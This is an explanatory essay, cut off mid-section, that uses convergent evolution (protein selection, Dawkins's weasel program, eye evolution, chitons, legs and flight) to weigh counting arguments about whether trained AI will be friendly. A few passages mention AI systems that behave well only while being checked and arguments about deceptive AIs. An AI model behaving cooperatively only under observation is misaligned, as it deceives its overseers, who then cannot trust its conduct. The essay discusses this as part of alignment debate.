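# Convergent evolution, rare designs and the dispositions of trained AI

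## What does it mean for a trait to be rare among possible designs?

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar features in separate lines of descent. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, for example, each evolved flight from ancestors that could not fly. Biologists know of many such cases, which seem surprising because nearly all the things DNA could in principle encode could not fly, see or live at all. A feature can therefore be very rare among possible designs and still evolve repeatedly.

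AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some people in the field think friendly minds are a tiny share of all possible minds, and see this as a reason to expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Others reply that a small share is weak evidence of danger, because nobody builds a mind by picking one at random.

In an online disagreement in 2026, one participant asked the other to imagine a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with a quadrillion layers. What such a network does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Across all possible settings of the weights, some fraction of the networks would be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The commenter thought that only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly to people. Anyone who wanted a good chance of getting a friendly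 network would have to add a lot of very specific information to the rule for choosing the weights.

The other participant agreed that this was a reasonable place to start, then applied the same argument to animals. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an organism, some would produce one at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these intelligent organisms would have legs, since most would be mere blobs of brain. By the same reasoning, anything smarter than a mouse should almost certainly be legless, yet evolution produced legs. The participant concluded that it is apparently not very hard to set up a selection process that produces legs, and that we do not know how hard it is to set up one that produces AI systems that do not kill us. One could dispute the choice of legs as an example.

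The two agreed more than this suggests. The first said that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting estimate, and the second accepted that counting provides some evidence. They disagreed about how much weight the count should keep once a selection process begins. Making progress on that question requires knowing what is being counted.

### Counting designs

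A *design space* is the set of all possible designs of some kind. For example, the DNA sequences exactly 1,000 letters long form a design space with 4^1000 members, or about 10^602, because each place can hold any of four letters. The settings of a given network's weights form another. If the network has a billion weights and each takes up 16 bits of memory, there are 2^16,000,000,000 settings. A design counts as possible here if someone could write it down, even if it wouldn't work or no process could produce it.

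Yampolskiy (2014) argues briefly that minds can be counted in this way, and credits the philosopher Aaron Sloman with having written about a space of possible minds thirty years earlier. If materialism is true, accurate software simulations of animal and human minds are possible. Such a simulation would be a computer program, just as an artificially intelligent agent is, so we can treat the space of all minds as the space of programs that exhibit intelligence. This represents minds as strings of bits, but leaves open which strings count as minds. Programs can also be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and they can't all have the same positive probability if the probabilities must add up to one. One must either cap their length or give some programs more weight than others, usually the short ones.

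Biologists distinguish the *genotype*, the inherited instructions, from the *phenotype*, the form or behaviour that the instructions produce. A mouse's DNA is its genotype, and its four legs are part of its phenotype. In a neural network, the weights roughly correspond to the genotype and the behaviour to the phenotype. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

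It follows that counting genotypes and counting phenotypes are different exercises. Suppose (a toy case) that a creature has three genetic switches and grows legs only if all three are on. There are eight genotypes and one of them has legs, so legs have a share of 1/8. But there are only two phenotypes, legged and legless, and if we draw from those two evenly the share is 1/2. Now let mutation be lopsided, so that each switch is on with probability 0.9. Legs then come up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is about 0.73. None of these answers is mistaken. They go with different *sampling measures*, a sampling measure being the rule that says how likely each design is to be drawn. Write μ(x) for the probability that the rule gives to design x. The share of a trait is then the sum of μ(x) over all the designs that have it, and only when μ treats every design alike does this come down to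 counting heads. Without a μ, "rare" has no definite meaning. (Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle, makes the same trouble with three natural measures and three different answers.)

All this is easy to miss when people talk about a random person, because everyone knows which population the person is drawn from. LessWrong's *Mind design space*, a glossary entry on a web forum where much of the AI debate takes place, notes that one can safely assume a stranger has the standard emotions, sight and hearing, and a language. One could actually draw a person at random from the human population, but there is no such population of possible minds. People also share these traits because of the pressures their ancestors lived under, so even confident assumptions about a stranger depend on a selection process.

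Both participants in the 2026 exchange were asking about conditional shares, not shares of the whole space. The commenter asked how many of the *superintelligent* networks are friendly, and the person replying asked how many of the *mouse-clever* genomes have legs. A conditional share is the probability of having both properties divided by the probability of having the one already given. The choice of condition can change the share greatly. Legs would presumably be much more common among genomes for a clever animal that has to chase its food over dry land than among genomes for anything clever.

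### Selection, and how training does it

*Selection* is any process that keeps or strengthens some variants because of how they perform. Hares that outrun foxes leave more young than those that do not, so the next generation is on average a little faster. A *convergent trait* is one that lineages reach independently, from different starting points, because they face similar selection. Bird and bat wings are convergent. A bird flies on feathers attached to its forearm, and a bat flies on a membrane stretched over four very long fingers.

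Two species can share a trait that isn't convergent, because both may have inherited it from a common ancestor. ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a freely rotating part, is essentially the same in bacteria, plant chloroplasts and animal mitochondria because they share it by descent. Once many other genes depend on a gene, nearly any change to it breaks something, so ATP synthase has changed little in some two billion years. Its presence in many species therefore counts as only one origin, and we can't infer from it how often the machine would evolve again from scratch.

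The opposing idea is *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on the starting point or on earlier events. A monkey grips with a thumb that is a true finger, while a giant panda grips with an enlarged wrist bone, because the two lineages started with different anatomy. The panda's wrist bone shows both convergence and contingency, since it serves the same function as the monkey's thumb but evolved from a different part.

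Training is also selection under the broad definition, but a training program calculates which changes to make, whereas natural selection acts on chance mutations. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. The training program gives the network an example and measures how far its output is from the correct one as a single number, called the loss. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each weight, and subtracts a small constant times that slope from the weight to reduce the loss. It repeats this with more examples a very large number of times. Language models first learn in this way to predict the next word of texts written mostly by people. Developers then train them further, again by small changes to the weights, to give answers that human raters or automatic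 checks score highly.

*Training pressure* is anything in this process that makes one behaviour more likely than another to be kept or strengthened. If raters give better marks to answers that agree with them, they create pressure towards agreeing, whether or not anybody intended it.

The trait at issue in the AI dispute is a *cooperative disposition*, which is a lasting tendency to serve or respect the aims of others, here chiefly people, even where acting otherwise would benefit the system and go unnoticed. An AI bookkeeper with such a disposition would report its own costly error even if no audit could ever find it. The last condition excludes a system that behaves well only while somebody is checking. That system looks cooperative during the check, but it has a different trait, quite possibly with a different share of the design space.

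### Yudkowsky's map of possible minds

Much of the debate goes back to a diagram in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. The diagram shows the space of possible minds as a sphere. All human beings fit into one tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far cleverer than we are but would still in some sense be people. A wider region holds the posthuman minds, which include everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is for minds in general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection is in that larger space but outside the sphere, since it designs complicated things without being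 a mind.

The map has no scale, so the areas of its regions don't indicate their probabilities. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay against this style of reasoning, that the posthuman region takes up about half of the diagram, although it would be an extremely small share of all possible minds.

Yudkowsky drew the map to argue that AIs, unlike human beings, do not form a natural class. Human beings share a brain architecture, whereas he uses "AI" to cover everything outside the dot, and he thinks two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He therefore considers it a trick question to ask what AIs will want. He also points out that, among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that *all* of them do something has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* does it has as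 many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do a thing or that none do.

The arithmetic is suggestive but not conclusive, because the chances are not independent. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. This limit applies to all two-to-the-trillionth possible designs, and longer programs would be no exception. Yudkowsky allows for such limits by speaking only of *almost* any logically consistent property. Still, it is hard to think of a comparable law for goals.

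People have since used the map for two purposes, and the difference between them is large.

One claim about possible minds is that a mind could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. The claim is only that such a mind could exist, so one instance would establish it, whether paperclip maximisers are half of all minds or one in 10^1000. The thesis therefore doesn't depend on a sampling measure. Even Gyges finds it roughly correct, though Gyges thinks that how intelligent something is and what it wants are at least somewhat related in some cases. The same argument shows that a friendly superintelligence is possible, as well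 as a murderous one. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement in an online reference work, says that if most mind designs have some property we dislike, we may still be able to find a special design that lacks it.

The other purpose is to show that a friendly mind is *improbable*. Gyges quotes two statements to this effect. The first is that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to maximize) would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. The second is that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Both are claims about probability, so they do need a measure. "Randomly generated" means nothing until someone specifies how the generator works. The claim about trained AI needs a measure over the results of training runs, which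 a count of all possible minds can't supply by itself. Gyges observes that the literal counterpart of drawing a mind at random would be to set up a large network and never train it, and that the output of such a network is useless. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the step from "more numerous" to "more likely" in a related argument about deceptive AIs, though that step is still disputed.

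Claims that a trait is improbable usually leave out the measure, but that isn't reason enough to dismiss them, because a measure can be supplied. If each letter of the DNA is chosen by a fair four-sided die, or each bit of each weight by a coin flip, then a trait has a definite share of the possible designs, even if nobody can compute it. Legs would be very rare under the die measure, and so would wheels on axles for rolling along the ground. Yet evolution has produced legs, while no known animal has such wheels. Predicting whether selection will produce a trait therefore requires knowing more than how rare it is under a stated measure.

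## How does selection reach designs that random search would miss?

Suppose that one bacterium in a trillion can withstand a new poison, and that each exposure doubles the ratio of resistant cells to ordinary ones. After ten exposures the ratio has grown about a thousandfold, since 2^10 is 1,024. After forty, resistant cells are about as common as ordinary ones, and after fifty they make up 99.9 per cent of the population. Someone who tested cells one at a time would have to test about a trillion to find the first resistant one.

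Selection can sift a population, making variants that already exist more common. Sifting is fast because the gains multiply, but it can't create a missing trait. If no cell in a population resists a poison, forty rounds of doubling still leave no resistant cells. Whether sifting can find a trait therefore depends on the trait's share of the possible designs and the number of variants available. A random pool of 10^13 variants will probably contain a trait found in one in 10^12 designs, but the chance that it contains a trait found in one in 10^40 is about 10^-27. To reach a trait that rare, selection has to build it by keeping partial versions and adding to them, which works only if the partial versions are themselves useful.

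### Sifting random proteins

How far sifting alone can go depends on how rare working parts are, and one experiment measured this for proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which living things commonly use 20 kinds. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak (2001) made 6 × 10^12 random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and looked for any that would stick to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. Each protein stayed attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it, so recovering a protein also recovered the instructions for making it. They ran the mixture through a column containing ATP, washed away the proteins that did not stick, copied the RNA of those that did, and repeated the procedure.

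*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2 per cent of the library bound to the column after eight rounds of selection. The search found four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any protein then in the databases. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 would have a given function of this kind. On that estimate, each round increased the proportion of functional proteins about seventeenfold on average.

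There are 20^80 possible proteins of this length, or about 10^104. The library held only about one in 10^91 of them, yet several of those bound ATP. If the estimate of one in 10^11 is right, the whole space contains about 10^93 proteins that bind ATP. We therefore can't predict how long a search will take from the size of the design space alone, because we also need to know how many of the designs work.

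Calculations about the improbability of life often ignore how many different designs would work. One of the four chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, has 146 amino acids. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there are 20^146, or about 10^190, possible chains of that length. Isaac Asimov called this the haemoglobin number, and it gives the odds against getting exactly that chain by luck. The odds against getting *some* chain that carries oxygen well enough must be shorter, but how much shorter can't be worked out from the chain's length alone.

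However, one in 10^11 is not a general rate for working parts. Brem notes that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so 10^11 random proteins might not include even one that works alone. Sticking to a molecule is also a fairly simple task. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* (2024) notes that random chains rarely fold into orderly soluble shapes, and that it is much easier to see how evolution improved enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, than how the first ones arose.

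After sifting their original library for proteins that bound ATP, Keefe and Szostak mutated the survivors and selected again. By then, 34 per cent of the library bound ATP. The eight proteins they then purified shared about 80 per cent of their sequence. Mutation had produced variants that the original library probably lacked, and selection had kept the better ones.

### Building a phrase letter by letter

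The best-known illustration of how selection builds designs step by step is in Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A monkey has to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, on a typewriter with 26 capital letters and a space bar. There are 27^28, or about 10^40, strings of that length, so a monkey that starts afresh each time needs about 10^40 tries on average. If it instead keeps every correct character and retypes only the wrong ones, each position takes 27 keystrokes on average, because each keystroke has a 1/27 chance of being right. The whole phrase then takes an average of 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes.

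Dawkins's own program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was closest to the target phrase, and then copied that one. It did not lock letters in place. Three runs reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first took about half an hour, and Dawkins reckoned that the same computer would need some 10^30 years if it started afresh with every try. He called the successful procedure *cumulative selection*, in which each improvement, however slight, becomes the basis for the next.

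The example is unrealistic in two ways. Nature has no finished phrase to compare things with, as Dawkins admits. Selection favours an early wing only if it helps its owner now, even if just by breaking a fall, and not because it might lead to flight. The example also assumes that each correct letter helps regardless of the others, which is the main reason the search is so fast. If only complete words counted, finding the eight letters of METHINKS would take about 27^8 tries, or 280 billion, and the shorter words would add little to the total. If only the complete phrase counted, the search would again take about 10^40 tries. The number of tries therefore grows exponentially with the length of the longest stretch that has to be right before it gives any advantage, not with the length of the whole phrase.

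Despite these objections, it remains true that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with length, while the number of steps needed to get from any one to another grows only linearly. A phrase twice as long has about 10^80 possible versions, but the monkey that keeps correct letters needs only 1,512 keystrokes. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) give the general case, in which M keys and n characters allow M^n strings but require only about n × M keystrokes. Similarly, there are 10^602 DNA sequences of 1,000 letters, but no two differ in more than 1,000 places. Short routes therefore exist even in enormous spaces, and the open question is whether the steps along them are advantageous.

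Biologists often picture evolution as a search over a landscape, where the height of each genotype represents how well its bearer does. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no search method beats any other, even blind guessing, when results are averaged over all possible landscapes. Some people have used these theorems to argue against evolution. The main reply, explained in *A critique of Chatterjee et al. The time scale of evolutionary innovation* (Wilke, 2014), is that evolution takes place only on biological landscapes, which tend to be smooth enough for selection to beat blind guessing.

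Wilke notes that on a perfectly smooth landscape with a single peak, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the length of the sequence, because a population can work on all the letters at once. If every wrong letter gets one new try per round, 26/27 of the wrong letters stay wrong each time, and a phrase of 28 letters is down to about one wrong letter after 88 rounds. Doubling the phrase's length adds only about 18 rounds. The search can take far longer on a rugged landscape, where the value of one change depends on which others have already happened. How smooth the landscape is for a particular organ is an empirical question that the typing-monkey example can't answer.

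### From a patch of cells to an eye

For the eye, we can work out much of the landscape from optics. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. The patch responds to light but forms no image. In their sequence, it first sinks into a pit, so light from any one direction reaches only some of the cells. The rim of the pit then closes in until the opening acts rather like a pinhole. Finally, part of the transparent filling becomes denser and turns into a lens. They calculated how much spatial detail the eye could pick up along the way and found that it could increase throughout.

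They divided the sequence into steps of 1 per cent, such as a length growing by 1 per cent or a protein becoming 1 per cent more concentrated. It took 1,829 steps, which together multiply to 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. To convert this into time, they used a standard formula from animal and plant breeding:

change per generation = heritability × intensity of selection × variation

Nilsson and Pelger set heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that passes to their offspring, at 0.5, a common value. They assumed that individuals typically differ from the average by 1 per cent. They set the intensity of selection at 0.01, which means that the animals that breed are on average only a hundredth of a standard deviation better than the population. Multiplying the three gives 0.00005, so the average eye changes by 0.005 per cent per generation. At that rate, an 80-million-fold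 change takes about 364,000 generations (1.00005^n = 80 million). At one generation a year, that is very short compared with the several hundred million years in which animals have had eyes.

Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out. They laid out a sequence of changes to an eye, checked that each change improved its vision, and calculated how long a population would take to go through the sequence if selection constantly favoured more spatial detail. They did not simulate a population of eyes mutating and competing, although people sometimes call the work a computer simulation of evolution.

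The 1994 model also starts rather late in the evolution of the eye. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, lists four innovations that led to efficient eyes: good light-sensitive pigments, a dark screen that makes a cell respond only to light from certain directions, folded membranes in the receptor cells, and focusing optics. The model's starting patch already has receptors and a dark backing, so the model mostly covers the optics. It also leaves out the nervous system. Selection acts on eyes through the behaviour they guide, and a sharper image is no use to an animal that cannot process it. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, a later project that lets users rerun the model with other settings, supported the original estimate of 364,000 generations in preliminary tests, but names the missing nerve circuits as a limitation.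 The estimate is good evidence that evolving the eye's shape was not the slow step. It is weaker evidence about how long the whole visual system took to evolve, and no evidence about how often eyes evolved.

### When cumulative selection fails

Cumulative selection requires heritable variation, small steps that each increase fitness, enough trials and time, and selection that keeps favouring the same traits. The formula for the eye assumes most of these conditions.

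Clouds sometimes look like weasels, but they have no inheritance through which selection could improve the likeness. They do break up into smaller clouds, but Dawkins observes that for selection to work, the pieces would also have to resemble their parent more than they resemble other clouds. Since they do not, each weasel-shaped cloud is a new coincidence, and the likeness would not improve even over a billion years.

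The need for each step to be useful also affects theories of how proteins began. The biologist Andrei Lupas told ASBMB Today that function must have come before complexity, because otherwise nothing would have driven complexity to emerge. On this view, the earliest useful amino acid chains were too short to fold.

Even a beneficial mutation usually dies out the first time it appears. A new mutation with an advantage s has only about a 2s probability of spreading through a population, since most new mutations are lost by chance while they are still rare. An essay on Read the Sequences, an online collection of writings about reasoning, gives the example of a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation but gives only a 6 per cent chance of spreading. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred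 generations. The average wait for one that spreads is then about 1,700 generations, which is no obstacle over geological time but a serious one for a small population that must adapt quickly.

Evolution also takes longer when selection changes direction. If sharper vision helped in 60 per cent of generations and did equal harm in the other 40 per cent, the eye would evolve at a fifth of the speed, taking about 1.8 million generations instead of 364,000. If it helped in half the generations and harmed in the other half, there would be no progress on average.

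Dawkins discovered by accident how much a search depends on recognising a good step. He had written a program that draws branching stick figures called biomorphs. Each figure has nine genes, which are whole numbers that control features such as the angles and lengths of its branches. Each offspring has one of its parent's genes raised or lowered by 1, so a figure has 18 possible offspring, and Dawkins chose by eye which of them to breed from. He began with a dot and expected trees, but to his delight he got insect-like figures with eight legs. He then realised that he had no record of their genes.

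He set out to breed them again. He knew the genes he had started from, and had pictures of the insects and their ancestors. The search was still long and tedious, and several times he seemed to be getting close and then followed a false trail. Martin and colleagues reconstructed the problem with a similar beetle-shaped figure, 13 mutations away from a dot. The chance of making those 13 changes at random in one particular order is 1/18^13, or about 5 × 10^-17. Many other routes lead to the same figure, so the chance of a random walk being there is closer to the beetle's share of the genotypes they examined, which is 4 in 46 million.

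Inheritance worked perfectly in Dawkins's program, the steps were small, and he knew exactly what he wanted. But he could see only the drawings, and the offspring that looks most like an insect need not be the one whose genes are closest to the insect's. When he finally found his insects, or something indistinguishable from them, he wrote down the values of their nine genes. After that he could breed them from any starting point, even though the space was just as large and the insects just as rare, because he could check each gene separately, much as the typing program checks letters.

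In nature nobody has the nine numbers, and Martin and colleagues count it as a weakness of both examples that so many intermediate steps have to be improvements. They also describe something that makes the requirement easier to meet. Many mutations change the genes without changing the figure, so a lineage can drift through them at no cost until a useful change is one mutation away. A route that uses such mutations passes through fewer different figures on its way from dot to beetle, and so needs fewer steps that pay. (Some figures also arise by mutation far more often than others, which is a separate influence on what evolves.)

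Dawkins found the insects easily the first time because he wasn't looking for those particular insects. He bred from whichever figures he liked, and once one began to look like an insect, he kept its most insect-like offspring, whichever insect that led to. Keefe and Szostak also selected broadly, keeping any protein that stuck to their column.

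## What do eyes, limbs and flight show about repeated evolution?

How often a trait has evolved depends on how broadly we define it, just as Dawkins found it much easier to breed an insect of some kind than one particular insect. In 1977 the zoologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr compared animals' light-sensing organs and concluded that they had evolved independently at least 40 times, and possibly 65 or more. Many of these organs are patches or pits that form no image. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, gives a later figure of at least 49 lineages. Orgogozo sorts the organs into six types, from flat eyespots to single-lens camera eyes, and counts at least five independent origins for each type. So eyes may have evolved dozens of times if we count every light-sensing organ, but closer to five times if we count only those built like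 ours.

The best-known example of separately evolved camera eyes is found in vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. In both, a lens throws an image onto a sheet of receptors, the retina. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, according to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). One difference between the two eyes reflects their separate histories. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot, whereas in cephalopods they leave from behind. No vertebrate is known to have reversed this arrangement. Vertebrates instead evolved brain circuits that make up for the missing part of the picture, as Orgogozo points out.

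### Inherited parts

Eyes that evolved separately can still have parts in common. Shulman and Bostrom note that eyes in all lineages detect light with proteins called opsins and share some control genes, such as Pax6, which the common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had. Pax6 helps start eye development. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse version of the gene in parts of fruit flies that normally have no eyes. The extra eyes that grew there were fly eyes, not mouse eyes. Biologists call it *deep homology* when organs that evolved separately depend on the same ancient genes.

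Some biologists go further and conclude that the animal eye evolved only once. *Algal Ocelloids and Plant Ocelli*, a review mainly about light sensing in plants and algae, takes this view because Pax6 and two other genes play key roles in eyes from flatworms to humans. Nilsson, however, finds that light-sensing systems share many components but that clear cases of common descent are rare. The disagreement is smaller if we consider the parts of the eye separately. *De Novo Assembly and Characterization of Two Transcriptomes Reveal Multiple Light-Mediated Functions*, a study of scallop eyes, notes that receptor cells, the genes that pass on their signals, and lens proteins may have different histories. Opsins, for example, can be much older than the lenses that focus light on them.

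Some of the inherited parts were already working together. After light strikes an opsin, the pigment inside it has to return to its original shape. Squid have a system for this that is older than cephalopod eyes, according to *The rhodopsin-retinochrome system for retinal re-isomerization predates the origin of cephalopod eyes*. *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* describes a marine worm larva that steers by light, using eyes that give it the equivalent of two pixels, and suggests that image-forming eyes may have evolved repeatedly from eyes like these.

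The dozens of origins therefore show how readily eyes evolve in animals that already have opsins and genes for placing light receptors. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) quotes Mayr's verdict that evolving eyes is "not at all improbable", which seems right for such animals. But even if the opsins and genes had arisen through a one-in-a-million accident, the animals that inherited them could still have evolved dozens of kinds of eye.

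### Four recent cases in chitons

Chitons are molluscs that cling to rocks under a shell of eight plates. They are a good test of repeated evolution because several lineages evolved vision fairly recently while keeping much the same body and way of life. In *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems*, Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024) built the most complete family tree of chitons to date and used it to infer which ancestors could see. All living chitons have aesthetes, tiny sense organs in the shell that can respond to light but don't provide vision. Two lineages also evolved thousands of eyespots, which are small clusters of receptors, and two others evolved hundreds of shell eyes, each with a lens made of shell material.

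The evolutionary tree of chitons showed that eyespots and shell eyes each arose directly from aesthetes. Speiser had expected a steady progression from aesthetes to eyespots to shell eyes, he told Quanta Magazine for *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024). The number of slits through which nerves leave the front shell plate seems to determine which of the two a lineage can evolve. Most chitons with shell eyes have ten slits or fewer, as do most chitons with only aesthetes, while those with eyespots have between 14 and 21.

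In the genus *Chiton*, the extra slits came before the eyespots, since its closest relatives have 13 to 16 slits and no eyespots. The other eyespot lineage has no sighted and sightless branches to compare, so the evidence about which change came first is mostly from one case. More slits alone are not enough, since Varney and colleagues found that neither kind of eye evolved where only the slits multiplied. The lineages that gained vision also tend to have more densely packed aesthetes.

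*Chiton* acquired its eyespots within about seven million years. Nilsson and Pelger's model of eye evolution takes 364,000 generations, which would be about 1.1 million years at three years per generation. However, the model ends with an eye that has a lens, which eyespots lack.

### Wings and legs

Powered flight has evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Insects kept all six legs and evolved wings whose anatomical origin biologists still debate. The other three groups modified the forelimb they inherited from early land vertebrates, which had one upper bone, two lower bones, a wrist and fingers. Pterosaurs supported most of the wing with one very long finger, whereas bats use four. Because all three vertebrate groups started with the same forelimb, we can't use them to judge how easily an animal without arms would evolve flight.

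Four is also a small number considering how many animals might have evolved powered flight. Flying squirrels and sugar gliders both glide on skin stretched between their limbs, but neither has evolved powered flight. Orgogozo asks why no marsupial ever flew, given that the other main group of mammals produced bats.

Legs evolved separately in vertebrates and in arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. Their last common ancestor was the same wormlike animal that we share with octopuses, and it presumably had no legs. Limbs also show some deep homology, since both groups build them using versions of a gene called Distal-less. Land vertebrates, however, including mice, crows, elephants and apes, all inherited their four limbs from one group of fish with fleshy fins, more than 350 million years ago. Whales have since lost the hind pair, and snakes have lost all four.

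In the 2026 exchange, legs served as an example of a trait that evolution produced even though it is extremely rare among possible designs. The example shows that a selection process can reach such a trait. A single origin would be enough to show this, and legs have evolved at least twice.

It is much weaker evidence of how *reliably* selection produces legs, because the many clever animals with legs are not independent data points. Suppose one theory gives legs a 90 per cent chance of evolving in a suitable lineage, and another gives them a 10 per cent chance. If each of the roughly 7,000 species of mammals had evolved legs independently, the evidence would favour the first theory by a factor of 9^7000, or about 10^6,680. Since mammals all inherited their legs from a single origin, the factor is only 9.

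The clever animals with legs also had them long before they had large brains. Octopuses became clever without legs, unless their arms count, and dolphins are clever although their ancestors stopped walking. So selection for intelligence doesn't seem to produce legs. Legs evolve where they help an animal move, and we can't infer from this example whether AI training contains any comparable pressure towards friendliness. Eyes would have been a better example, because they evolved independently dozens of times, but they too evolved because they were useful to the animals that had them.

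### Successes, failures and levels

To estimate how likely a trait is to evolve, we need to know both how many times it evolved and how many lineages faced the same pressure without evolving it. Orgogozo observes that biologists generally pick out striking examples of convergence first and look for a shared environmental cause afterwards. For instance, many animals in snowy places are white, which suggests a rule about camouflage, but the snow flea lives on snow and is black, perhaps because a dark body absorbs more warmth and it has few predators to hide from.

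In mosquitoes, one change to a protein gives strong resistance to organophosphate insecticides. Researchers found the change in five species but not in 12 others. It replaces the amino acid glycine with serine at one position in the protein. If the DNA code for that glycine is GGC, changing one letter produces AGC, which codes for serine, while GGA and GGG need two changes. Only the five resistant species had GGC. Before the insecticide arrived, this difference in DNA had no effect on the protein, so nobody could have predicted from the mosquitoes' phenotypes which species would evolve the change.

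Anyone claiming convergence should also state the level at which the outcomes agree. All four chiton lineages evolved spatial vision, so they agree in function, but two have one type of structure and two have another. Lineages can also agree at the level of genes. In 13 populations of stickleback fish that had lost or reduced their pelvis, researchers found nine separate deletions that all affected the same stretch of 488 DNA letters. Four of the populations had no such deletion and must have changed in some other way. Predicting a function is usually safer than predicting a structure or a gene, but the prediction is less specific. Orgogozo describes the difficulty as finding concepts broad enough to cover many cases and precise enough to be informative.

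### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for contingency in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. The Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada, contains many Cambrian animals with body plans unlike any alive today. The ones whose descendants survived did not seem obviously superior to Gould, so he compared extinction to a lottery. If ten of a hundred designs survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal from the Burgess Shale, was a relative of the vertebrates, and Gould thought that with slightly different luck there would have been no vertebrates.

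The figure of 17 trillion is itself a counting argument, and it makes a repeat of the same outcome very unlikely only if all the sets of survivors are about equally probable. Gould recognised this, and said that if better anatomy had determined survival, the same ten would win every time. The number therefore adds little to his case, which depends on the fossils and on accidents such as the asteroid that helped to end the age of dinosaurs.

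Simon Conway Morris, who had also studied the Burgess fossils, reached the opposite view. He argues that physics and the environment leave only a few good ways to do most things, and that lineages will evolve them whichever ones survive. If evolution were replayed, he would expect trees to appear and to be green, because he thinks no molecule is better than chlorophyll at using light to drive the chemistry of photosynthesis. He can point to many convergences. Dolphins, many fish and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have the same streamlined shape, and Orgogozo reports 13 types of mammal, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel, that evolved both among the marsupials of Australia and among placental mammals elsewhere.

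The two views are partly compatible, since Gould was mostly asking which lineages would survive and Conway Morris is mostly asking which ways of life would reappear. If *Pikaia* had died out, some other animal might have become the fast, streamlined swimmer. But they disagree about whether anything like human intelligence would evolve again. The list of convergences is weaker evidence on this question than it looks, because it leaves out the failures and because marsupials and placentals, both being mammals, had a great deal in common to begin with. Octopus intelligence is more useful evidence, because the octopus lineage separated from ours before either had much of a brain. Experiments can rerun evolution only on a far smaller scale.

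### Traits that arose once or twice

When a trait has evolved only once, biologists often infer that it was unlikely to evolve at all. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) questions that inference for phototrophy, the ability to live off light. Phototrophy has evolved exactly twice, once using chlorophyll and once using rhodopsin, a small protein that holds a single molecule of retinal, the pigment that animal eyes also use. Both systems can store energy by pumping protons across a membrane. Rhodopsin pumps one proton per photon absorbed, while the chlorophyll system typically pumps two to four but needs at least five times as much protein.

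Their first comparison uses a simple formula for the energy that a system delivers per unit of protein:

F = V × L / (K + L)

Here L is the brightness of the light, V is the system's maximum rate, and K is the brightness at which it reaches half that rate. In very bright light, F is close to V, and rhodopsin does better because it is so small. In dim light, F is about L × V/K, and chlorophyll does better because it catches more of the light. In a fuller model that also lets each system grow extra light-gathering pigment, the two perform equally at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, or roughly a tenth of full sunlight.

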